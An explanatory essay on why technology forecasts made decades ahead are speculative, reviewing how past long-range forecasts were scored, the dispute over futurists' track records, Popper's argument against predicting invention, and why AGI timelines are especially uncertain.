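# Why technology forecasts decades ahead are speculative, and why AI's wide range of possible outcomes makes them harder

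## What a long-range forecast claims and what makes it speculative

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines and methods people will have in the future, how well they will work and what they will cost. Governments and companies depend on it whenever they plan projects that take many years, such as power grids or weapons programmes. "Long-range" has no official definition, but it usually means at least ten years ahead. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) described an early systematic attempt at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to forecast ten to fifty years ahead.

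In 2020, a team led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory asked 140 wind-power experts how much electricity from wind would cost in future. According to Berkeley Lab's *Experts Predictions for Future Wind Energy Costs Drop Significantly* (2021), the experts' best guess was that the cost per unit would fall by 37% to 49% between 2019 and 2050, depending on whether the turbines are on land, fixed to the seabed or floating. They gave a 10% chance to a fall of 54% to 64%.

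The other forecast, by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the intellectual work people do. Cotra estimated how much computation training one would take, largely by analogy with the human brain and with evolution, and then how soon cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms would make that training feasible. The forecast centred on the 2050s, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

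Experts in both fields changed their minds quickly. The wind panel expected future costs only half as high as a similar panel had predicted in 2015. Cotra had moved her forecast to 2040 by 2022, and Astral Codex Ten now puts the original about twenty years too late. But 2050 has not come, and AGI had not arrived when that retrospective appeared, so in both cases the "error" is the difference between an old forecast and a newer one that may also be wrong.

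### Levels, dates and probabilities

The wind panel made a *level forecast*, which fixes a date and estimates how good or cheap the technology will be by then. The panel's date was 2050. Cotra made a *date forecast*, which fixes the level and estimates the year the technology will reach it. People who work on AI call this a "timeline". The *forecast horizon* is the number of years between making a forecast and the date it concerns. The wind panel's horizon was thirty years. In a date forecast, the horizon is also an estimate. Cotra's is thirty-odd years if the central estimate is right, and ten if AGI comes in 2030.

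A forecast of when a technology will arrive must specify a level of capability that people can recognise when it is reached. This is difficult for AGI because different definitions lead to different forecasts, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. Knowing that a technology is coming is also not enough to predict when it will arrive. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939. He was right, but he could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

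A *distributional forecast* gives probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of one number. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance of a year after 2065. So 2050 is the even-odds date only if AGI arrives before 2100. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it passes 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. These last figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

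A forecast given as a single year can mislead even when it has no conditions attached. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) illustrates this with the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for expecting powerful AI soon. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord expects that almost everyone who hears the median stated as "four years" will take it to mean three to five.

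*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should happen. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so if one event to which the wind experts gave a 10% chance happened, it would not by itself show that they had misjudged anything.

### What "speculative" means

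Distance is only part of what makes a forecast speculative. Forecasts do usually get more speculative the further ahead they look, and in everyday use "speculative" often just means "far off". *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which projects AI systems up to 2050, comes close to this usage when it describes its subject as "increasingly speculative the further out we consider". But astronomers predict eclipses decades or centuries ahead, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes in a review of AI forecasting. Those predictions aren't considered speculative, because astronomers have tested their model against a long record of eclipses and know how large its errors can be.

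A forecast is speculative when its likely error is unknown because there is no track record of similar forecasts and no tested model from which to estimate it. A speculative forecast may still come true, since the term describes only the evidence behind it.

A speculative forecast can turn out to be exactly right, and a false forecast can have a well-known error. For example, a 1972 forecast was for carbon dioxide in the air to reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which was about 10 parts per million above the measured figure. "Speculative" also doesn't mean "improbable". Winning a lottery is improbable but not speculative, because the odds follow from the number of tickets.

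Disagreement among experts does not show how far their forecasts are from the truth, because experts who read the same journals can share a mistake. In the RAND study, Gordon and Helmer asked 82 people, in six panels and over four rounds of questionnaires, for the dates of future developments. They summarised each answer as the year by which the development had an even chance of having happened. On average, the middle half of the answers covered a span about as long as the median's distance from the present, with the median a third of the way along it. For a development with a median thirty years off, that means answers from about twenty years to about fifty. Gordon and Helmer could measure this spread as soon as the last questionnaires were in, but not how far the panel as a whole was from the truth. They acknowledged this limit, writing, "No claims are made, or can be made, for the reliability"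 of the predictions.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

An obvious way to test long-range forecasting is to score old forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019) tried this in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how much to rely on such forecasts when making grants. Muehlhauser looked for studies that had scored large collections of long-range forecasts and commissioned a further study, but found little beyond seven reasons why past forecasting exercises are so hard to learn from.

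Much of the difficulty in scoring these forecasts comes from vague wording. One RAND item was "reliable weather forecasts", which nobody can score without deciding how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Another of Muehlhauser's examples is the expectation that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

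Here I think the RAND panel deserves a better defence than it gets.

The phrase comes from a prose summary near the end of the report. The panel dated a more specific item, a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. After Gordon and Helmer defined "comprehend" as the ability to respond to questions printed in English, the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000, with a median of 1990. No such machine existed by 2000, so the precise version can count as a miss, while the summary's phrase is too vague to be proved wrong.

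There may not be enough evidence to check even a precise forecast. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and older at about 232 million by 2000. Researchers who tried to score it found two sources, but their figures differed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and older.

Long-range forecasts also often omit probabilities. In 1977, a forecaster wrote that American cars "will" average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, but readers can't tell from that sentence whether the forecaster was 55% or 95% confident. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly calibrated if they gave each one 90%. Words like "likely" don't help much, because people use them for very different degrees of confidence.

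Even when forecasts include probabilities, judging them requires a baseline, because some questions are easy. Anyone can be perfectly calibrated about a fair coin, for example. A fair test compares the forecasts with those of a simple method, such as extending the past trend in a straight line. Muehlhauser found that such comparisons were mostly unavailable.

Incentives were also weak. Often nobody planned to check the forecasts, and some studies that planned to check them used a scoring rule that did not reliably reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance, and the penalty is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Saying 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while saying 100% gives only 0.40, so the rule rewards exaggeration. If the penalty is the *square* of the gap, saying 60% gives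 0.24 and saying 100% still gives 0.40, and the honest answer has the lowest expected penalty. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

The remaining two obstacles limit what we can infer from a good score. Few studies assigned forecasters to methods at random, so when one group does better, it is hard to tell why. The results also may not carry over to forecasts decades ahead. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run, were about events one to six months away.

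These faults show that the error of long-range forecasts is mostly unmeasured, not that the forecasts are bad. Better design could partly fix this, and Tetlock's earlier study of expert political judgment avoided most of the faults.

However well it is designed, a test of thirty-year forecasts takes thirty years. Researchers scoring such forecasts in 2026 have to use ones made in 1996 or earlier, and if the results suggest a better method, a test of that method on new forecasts will finish in 2056. Tetlock's study included questions with horizons of up to 25 years, but when the book on it came out in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and the last of the set were not due until 2026. In 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament on long-term risks to humanity. By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 near-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's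 *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and further questions come due in 2030. Accuracy over three years is presumably some evidence about accuracy over thirty, but only long-range data could show how much.

Revisions do give an early hint of how far off a forecast may be. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that wind experts in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be about 50% lower than the 2015 panel had. Because these central estimates differ by a factor of about two, at least one must miss by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of two) or more, and either could miss by much more.

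### The argument about AI

Many people think AI harder to forecast than wind turbines. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) contains a short version: technology forecasting is challenging in general, and forecasting AI is more so, partly because progress is difficult to measure and the applications are so broad and changeable. A more ambitious version starts from what AI might become:

1. Ordinary technology is already hard to forecast decades ahead.
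2. AI has a higher ceiling than ordinary technology.
3. The levels AI might have reached by a given date are more widely spread.
4. AI can speed up its own progress.
5. Therefore long-range AI timelines are especially unreliable.

"Ordinary technology" here means things like engines, solar panels and chemicals, which improve within roughly known limits and do no research themselves. A technology's *ceiling* is the highest performance it can reach, given physics, the task and the cost. A ceiling set by physics alone could be very far off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites Krauss and Starkman's calculation that the total computation possible in an expanding universe would allow Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue for about 600 years.

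The third premise is about *capability spread*, which is how widely AI's possible levels of ability on a given date vary. In the wind survey, the median outcome for 2050 and the one-in-ten outcome differ by less than a factor of two. Cotra's distribution for the computation needed to train a transformative AI covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. This contrast is only suggestive evidence for the premise, because the computation needed is a different quantity from the ability reached.

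For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 about AI speeding up its own progress. The researchers largely agreed that AI agents would get better at coding and mathematics and gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers of AI, but their predictions diverged past that point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the difficulty of forecasting to a tension between how much AI can contribute to research and how much more research each further step demands. It describes reliable forecasts as very challenging, particularly where AI improves AI in a loop.

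The ceiling and the spread are claims about how capable AI will be on a given date, but the conclusion is about when AI will reach a given capability. Someone who accepts all four premises still needs a reason to infer that timing from the claims about capability.

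## How forecasts made decades ahead have turned out

The argument about AI starts from the premise that ordinary technology is already hard to forecast decades ahead. Old forecasts can't settle whether this is true, because of the obstacles Muehlhauser identified, but several researchers have scored them and reported success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that gap arises because the researchers defined "success" differently, though some forecasters were presumably also better than others.

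### Whether the technology arrived at all

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts from industry and universities rate each item on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" at the top to "What?" at the bottom. An item passed if its average rating was "Okay", the second-highest grade, or better.

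About 45 of the hundred forecasts passed. The experts gave some of their best ratings to "pervasive business use of computers" and to satellite broadcasts directly to homes. They gave some of their worst to human hibernation lasting months or years, and to nuclear explosives for excavation and mining. According to a Bell Labs abstract of the paper, Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communications were right, and no other field did better than 50%.

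Whether 45% is a bad score depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2017) takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true, and gives a good argument for it. Kahn and Wiener followed the list with 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 are probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have thought each item on the main list more than 83% likely. If so, they expected more than 80 successes and got about 45. Muehlhauser accepts that they may have meant something weaker, but finds them overconfident on that reading too.

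Military forecasts from the 1990s seem to have done much better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). They could skip statements outside their field, so each statement got between four and ten ratings. Where ratings conflicted, the final score followed the prevailing view, with extra weight for whoever knew the field best.

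The average was 0.76. The 38 statements about sensing, cyberwarfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

The test was modest, though. A technology counted as having arrived if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had built and tested a complete system, was selling one, or was using one, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti chose this test because they wanted to score forecasts of technology, not politics, and armies often buy new weapons only when a war forces them to. That's reasonable, but it means the 0.76 score measures whether the technologies existed and is only weak evidence of whether anyone relied on them.

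Some of the forecasts also look easy, such as "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield," from a book published in 2000. Others contradict each other. One forecaster expected cameras on soldiers' helmets to feed live video into the network, while another expected networks to lack the capacity to distribute imagery on the battlefield at all. A planner who read both in 2000 had to choose between them, and an average over the whole collection would not have helped.

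Japan has the longest record of this kind. Its government has surveyed experts about every five years since around 1970, asking about technology up to thirty years ahead. These are *Delphi surveys*, which collect expert opinion by repeated questionnaire, as Gordon and Helmer did at RAND. According to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least in part. The assessments made roughly twenty years after each survey show how much depends on "in part":

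| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1970) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1991) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Some of these forecasts looked thirty years ahead and weren't yet due when they were assessed after twenty, so the column for full realisation understates how well they did. The later surveys also contained more basic science, which may explain the fall from 28% to 10%. In a later check on the surveys of the 1990s, the institute sent the topics it couldn't judge objectively to a panel of experts (*Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology*, 2023).

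Niyazov, Maibakh and colleagues (2026) re-examined only the transport forecasts in the Japanese surveys, in a paper that HSE, a university in Moscow, has publicised. The experts' medium-term forecasts were often wrong. Alexey Sukharev, one of the team, suggests that this may be because it was hard to tell which of several similar solutions would succeed commercially. For example, it was hard to foresee that battery cars would beat hydrogen cars. Kott and Perconti's test would still have counted an expert who favoured hydrogen as correct, because one of their 81 statements is that a hydrogen fuel cell will power a vehicle, and a single working vehicle is enough to make it true.

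### Whether it arrived on time

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, applied a stricter test to about 300 forecasts that each named a year. A forecast passed only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of that year. For example, a technology predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to appear between 1997 and 2003. For horizons of up to ten years, 38% to 39% of forecasts passed. For eleven years or more, 14% did. Fye and colleagues had discarded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, so the 14% covers only horizons of eleven to twenty years.

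Carie Mullins, who worked on that study, then applied the same 30% rule to longer forecasts. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), commissioned by Open Philanthropy, Mullins's team assessed forecasts of ten years or more about population, energy, the economy and technology. They came from sixteen reports, including the RAND study and *The Year 2000*. This time accuracy did not fall for longer forecasts. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 37% for forecasts of more than twenty years, and about a third for those in between. Technology forecasts alone also had a 37% success rate.

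Mullins compared these rates with random guessing, which would succeed about 21% of the time. All three groups of forecasts did better. The 21% is for a guesser who picks a horizon at random from 1 to 36 years, when the event is equally likely to fall in any year of a 59-year span. For a horizon of *t* years, the 30% rule allows a window of 1 + 0.6*t* years. The average horizon is 18.5 years, so the average window is 12.1 years, or about 21% of the span.

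But the window widens with the horizon, so a guess is also more likely to succeed. The window is 7 years for a ten-year forecast and 19 years for a thirty-year forecast, which gives a guess a 12% and a 32% chance of success. The ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing. Beyond twenty years, guessing succeeds 23% to 38% of the time, and the forecasters' 37% is only a little better than that, or no better at the longest horizons. This comparison is rough, because nobody thinks all 59 years are equally likely. Still, it suggests that forecasting skill does decline at longer horizons, as Fye and colleagues found, and that a scoring rule that becomes more lenient at longer horizons can hide the decline.

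Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded more often than those based on expert opinion, by 48% to 16% under the 30% rule. Almost all the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 RAND panel, so the 16% mostly reflects that panel's accuracy. A few of its failures are peculiar. For example, the panel expected soldiers to have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, although American troops had carried bazookas since 1942. Mullins's researchers assumed that they were misreading the item.

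Mullins overstates the results in concluding that every method beats guessing. The statistical test could show only whether a method did significantly worse than a guess. The expert forecasts scored 17% in the final analysis and the guesser scored 21%. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it is no evidence that the experts did better.

Fye and colleagues found that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when. But in the final sample of Mullins's later study, 19 of the 58 expert forecasts had come true at any time, compared with 52 of the 78 based on quantitative trends. One report supplied nearly all the expert forecasts, so the result may reflect that panel more than experts in general.

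Both studies also found that forecasters guess too early about as often as too late, which would contradict the usual criticism that futurists expect everything too soon. But Mullins's calculation covers only events that had happened by the time of the check. It leaves out 187 of 423 forecasts, most of which were presumably too early, if the events happen at all.

### What the scoring rules do

In Mullins's figures, 152 of the 423 forecasts (36%) came true within the allowed window, and another 84 came true outside it. Dropping the timing requirement would raise the success rate to 56%.

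Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as right if the technology existed by the predicted date, however early it appeared. Under Fye and colleagues' 30% rule, a technology predicted in 1995 for 2020 has to appear within seven and a half years of 2020. If it appeared in 2005, Fye and colleagues would mark the forecast wrong and Kott and Perconti would mark it right. If it appeared in 2025, the verdicts would be reversed. A technology that already existed in 1995 would also pass Kott and Perconti's test, which is how the easy items were counted as right.

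Partial credit made little difference to the result, because the scientists rated 71 of the 81 statements either 0 or 1. If only ratings above 0.5 count as right, the score is 73%. Partial credit matters much more in the Japanese surveys. The first survey scores 28% without it and 64% with it.

Kott and Perconti also report 89% on a measure that counts a forecast as good if researchers have made significant progress in the area and are still investing in it. This standard is easy to meet, because a weapon that is thirty years late can still pass.

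Forecasts with caveats are hard to score. Where a forecaster had written that a technology might become available if some line of research went well, Kott and Perconti rewrote this as a statement that it *will* be available. That probably lowered the accuracy they measured, since it turned a cautious "possibly" into an error whenever the technology failed to appear. Mullins excluded forecasts that used "may" or "could", and treated "likely" and "will" alike. Both decisions make scoring possible, but they discard what the forecasters wrote about their confidence, so calibration can't be measured.

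Measured success also depends on which forecasts get scored. Mullins's team could establish the facts for only 435 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to check, and nobody knows how the rest would have done. Success rates also varied widely between reports. Under the same scoring rule, NASA's *Outlook for Space* had a success rate of 68%, while the RAND panel's was one in six. With differences this large, the choice of reports could easily explain why Fye and colleagues found a 14% success rate for forecasts beyond ten years and Mullins found more than double that.

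Kott and Perconti point to another long-range study with a result close to theirs. In 1981 researchers predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. The agreement between the two studies means little, because someone tossing a coin for each item would get 13 or more right about one time in twenty, and mental health care in 2011 has no obvious bearing on tanks in 2020.

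### The dispute over futurists

*The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) presents these results as encouraging for planners. It says that long-range predictions of military technology are right "about 70-80 percent of the time", and that the Army should make them continuously and base its development programmes on them.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reached a milder version of the same view. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common objection was that people who predict the distant future are usually wrong. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), the consultancy Arb Research looked up the predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made in their non-fiction. Karnofsky chose these three science-fiction writers because they are famous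 for their stories, so nobody could say he had picked them for having been right.

Among predictions at least thirty years ahead, Asimov got 23 right and 29 wrong (44% right), Clarke got 129 right and 148 wrong (47%), and Heinlein got 19 right and 41 wrong (32%). In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. In 1997, US Army planners were still forecasting a combat vehicle that wouldn't touch the ground. Leech (2022) concludes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the three writers weren't great "but weren't terrible either".

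Karnofsky agrees that old forecasters were overconfident but rejects the complaint that they had nothing useful to say. On this view, Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were useful even though only 45% came true, but they should have stated 45% confidence in them.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, replied in September 2022 by grading the predictions of futurists on a Wikipedia list, which he used so that the choice would be independent. He graded the predictions strictly as written. Patrick Dixon scored 10%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%, and several others made predictions too vague to grade. Graders can differ widely, however. Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had scored him at 86%, counting as correct a dozen predictions that were off by a year or two. Luu went through the list that Diamandis cited and passed 4 out of 59.

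Luu objects that Karnofsky left "ambiguous" predictions and near misses out of the science-fiction writers' percentages, even though a near miss is still a miss. If they all count as wrong, Asimov's score falls to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. Luu also found that Arb had accepted some passages that aren't predictions, including a string of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting.

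These criticisms are fair and lower the numbers, but they don't bring the three writers anywhere near 7%, as Luu acknowledges. Strict grading also has problems. Kurzweil predicted that by the early 2000s robotic leg supports would let paraplegic people walk. Luu marked this wrong because nobody had deployed them on a meaningful scale, while allowing that a prototype might have existed. Kott and Perconti would have accepted a device in experimental use.

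The bigger problem is that neither side can measure well how hard the predictions were. Luu notes that Kurzweil's few successes were mostly dull, such as the prediction that the economy would not collapse. Arb graded each prediction by how far it departed from the conventional wisdom of its day, and Clarke did better on the hard ones (14 right, 10 wrong) than overall. But Arb's graders knew how things had turned out, and it's very hard for someone who owns a smartphone to judge how strange one would have sounded in 1964. A survey of informed people at the time would settle the matter, but there doesn't seem to be one for these predictions.

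The record supports Karnofsky's modest claim better than Kott's ambitious one. Thoughtful people have made specific, non-obvious predictions decades ahead and got a fair share of them right, but their record is still some way short of a basis for choosing weapons programmes.

### The technologies nobody forecast

All these scores leave out technologies that arrived but that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti admit this, calling it a "far more profound limitation" than the vague wording of the forecasts, and one that is common in the field.

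Scorers leave out the surprises because they start with a list of forecasts and count how many came true. To count the surprises, they would have to start with a list of the technologies that exist now and count how many of them somebody had forecast. A good result on one count doesn't imply a good result on the other. Suppose forecasters name 80 technologies and 60 of them arrive, for an accuracy of 75%. With that same accuracy, they would have missed a fifth of the important technologies if 75 arrived in all, and nine tenths if 600 did.

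For a military planner, the technologies that forecasts missed may matter most. Kott and Perconti write that failing to forecast a technology is "just as serious" as forecasting one that never comes, because an enemy may have built a weapon that the planner's own country never thought to fund. Their 76% measures how far the planner can trust an item on the list, but not how much the list leaves out.

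The simplest way for forecasters to be right more often is to leave out bold predictions, so greater accuracy can come with less coverage. The economist Bryan Caplan reports having won all 23 of his settled public bets. He did it largely by betting against other people's wild claims. Luu points out that a forecaster who works this way will never predict a big change until it is already very likely.

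Counting the technologies that forecasters failed to foresee would be difficult. Someone would have to list the technologies that arrived, decide whether a smartphone counts as one or many, and decide how accurate an old forecast must be to count as foreseeing one. A miss is easier to identify when a forecaster ruled a technology out. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who shaped American science policy, said that intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1957. But few people write down such predictions with a date, and Mullins's data contain none.

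This gap greatly weakens the favourable reading. Even if forecasters were right about three quarters of what they named, the world of 2020 could still have been mostly unfamiliar to them.

### The puzzle of information technology

Several studies have found that forecasts about computing and related technologies were more accurate than others. Albright's panel found the forecasts about computers and communications far better than the rest. Kott and Perconti found the same for military information systems, and calculated that a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but reported that nothing in their data explained the difference.

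This is surprising, because one would expect slow-changing technologies to be easier to forecast, and computing changed faster than almost anything else on these lists. Tanks in 2020, for example, looked much like tanks in 1991.

Albright thinks the reason is that the trends were steady. By 1967 computers were already getting more capable and cheaper every year, and forecasters who assumed this would continue were right. Kott adds that new inventions needn't break such a trend. Mechanical calculators gave way to vacuum tubes and then to transistors, and these inventions kept the amount of computation that $1,000 could buy rising along a fairly smooth curve that would otherwise have flattened out.

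Forecasts about computing may also have been easier to satisfy. "Pervasive business use of computers" could come true in many more ways than human hibernation could. This can't explain everything, since some of the military forecasts about information systems were quite specific, such as the forecast that the picture of the battlefield would update itself about every twenty seconds.

A steady trend is also not enough by itself to make a forecast accurate. Most of the futurists Luu graded relied on the progress of computers and still did badly. In 1998 Dixon correctly saw that phone lines were getting cheaper, but wrongly concluded that people would have many of them at home by 2005. Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the difference between the two kinds of technology "far from obvious".

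## Why inventions nobody has conceived cannot be forecast in detail

Old forecasts missed some technologies because nobody had thought of them yet. The philosopher Karl Popper believed that better methods could not fix this. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he claimed to have shown that, "for strictly logical reasons", nobody can predict the future course of history. His main target was Marxism, which holds that capitalism must eventually give way to socialism. But his argument depends on the growth of knowledge, so it applies even more directly to forecasts of technology.

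### Popper's argument

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the preface in five steps. The first three do most of the work:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper concludes from this that there can be no science of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that attempts to build one are misguided.

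The first premise is hard to deny. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would outgrow its resources and starve. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and managing land.

However, new knowledge affects some things more than others. A demographer can estimate how many forty-year-olds there will be in twenty years, because those people are already twenty. Popper accepts this and limits his conclusion to developments that depend on the growth of knowledge. He also allows conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what a tax cut will do. These exceptions leave room for much of the prediction done in social science, but for less of technology forecasting, because a new technology consists largely of new knowledge.

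Popper thought the second premise almost self-evident, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He also had a formal proof, which he published much later. He credited the proof's technique to the mathematician Alan Turing, according to the essay *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. Popper summarized the result as that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict "its own future results", as quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the preface.

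As a rough illustration, suppose someone asks a computer on Monday what it will have worked out by Friday. The computer can give the full answer only by doing the work it would have done by Friday, and if it does that on Monday, it will have reached the result on Monday instead of Friday.

Discoveries cannot be forecast by simulating the people who will make them. Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, points out that researchers can forecast some complicated social patterns, such as how a neighbourhood becomes segregated, by simulating them faster than they happen. But a simulation of the world's physicists accurate enough to show what they will discover in 2050 would itself produce the discovery, and people could read it today.

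### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre lectured on the subject in *The Sources of Unpredictability in Human Affairs* (1972) and gave the best-known version of the argument in *After Virtue* (1981), using an example he credits to Popper. Two people are talking in the Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first has to describe a rim, a hub and an axle, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the future because he has already invented it by describing it.

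MacIntyre argues that if an invention needs a radically new concept, anyone who predicts it in detail has to work out that concept, which is a large part of inventing it.

Conceiving an invention is a larger part of inventing it in some cases than in others. Someone who understands the wheel can probably make a crude one. But many people have described machines they had no idea how to build, long before those machines were invented. MacIntyre's argument is therefore much stronger for wheels than for spacecraft.

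MacIntyre also drew wider conclusions about social science. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, objected that if MacIntyre were right, science could not explain or predict anything social. A technology forecaster doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the wheel argument can be sound even if people are otherwise quite predictable.

### What the argument leaves open

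Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it now, but this doesn't prove that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know answers they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but the exam may contain only questions the students can answer.

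This is a good objection to the claim of a strictly logical proof, but it matters less to forecasters because historical evidence supports the same conclusion. Mises Wire itself accepts that people in the past failed to anticipate an enormous amount of later knowledge, and considers it likely that this will happen again.

The article also mentions, but doesn't pursue, the reply that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television, knowing what the device would do but not how to make one. Popper's argument rules out knowing the contents of a discovery in advance, but it doesn't rule out knowing that somebody will probably solve a problem that people can already state.

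In *The structure of invention*, the economist Arthur (2007) describes invention as linking a purpose to an effect that can serve it. Some inventors start with a need and look for an effect, while others notice a new effect and look for a use. A forecaster can list today's unmet needs and guess which ones inventors will meet, but can't list the uses of an effect that nobody has observed. Louis Pasteur, for example, was not looking for a vaccine when he injected chickens with a weakened culture of cholera and found that they later survived a strong one.

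Popper's argument also doesn't prevent forecasts of how fast a technology will improve. Engineers may have good grounds to expect solar panels to get cheaper over the next decade, even if they don't know which changes will make them cheaper. Forecasters can also use known physics to rule out some inventions. They can be confident, for example, that nobody will have built a working perpetual-motion machine by 2060.

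In a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, *Popper vs macrohistory* (2021), Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg discussed which kinds of prediction are possible and where Popper's critique "overshoots its goal".

The longtermism essay defends Popper against Max Daniel, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Daniel argued that predicting when dangerous AI will arrive is harder than predicting the climate in 2100, but is the same kind of problem. The essay replies that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasts rest on trends, which can stop.

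Laws do differ from trends, but the difference separates climate forecasting from AI forecasting less neatly than the essay suggests. The climate in 2100 also depends on how much carbon people burn, which depends on what they invent. Climate scientists therefore make a separate projection for each of several levels of emissions. Each projection uses physics to predict what would happen if emissions reached that level, which is the kind of conditional prediction Popper allowed. AI forecasters can make conditional predictions too, but they have no equally well-tested laws to connect the condition to the result.

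### Nuclear energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in England that people who hoped for power from atoms were talking "moonshine". Nine years later a nuclear reactor was running in Chicago. Rutherford's remark was more careful than it sounds, though people often cite it as a failure of forecasting.

The quotation collection *Ernest Rutherford* reproduces a fuller version from an October 1933 newspaper report. Rutherford called bombarding atoms "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". He added that the knowledge might have practical value some day, "but there is no indication of it yet". The newspaper's headline, "Power Flow From Atoms Impossible", was a much stronger claim.

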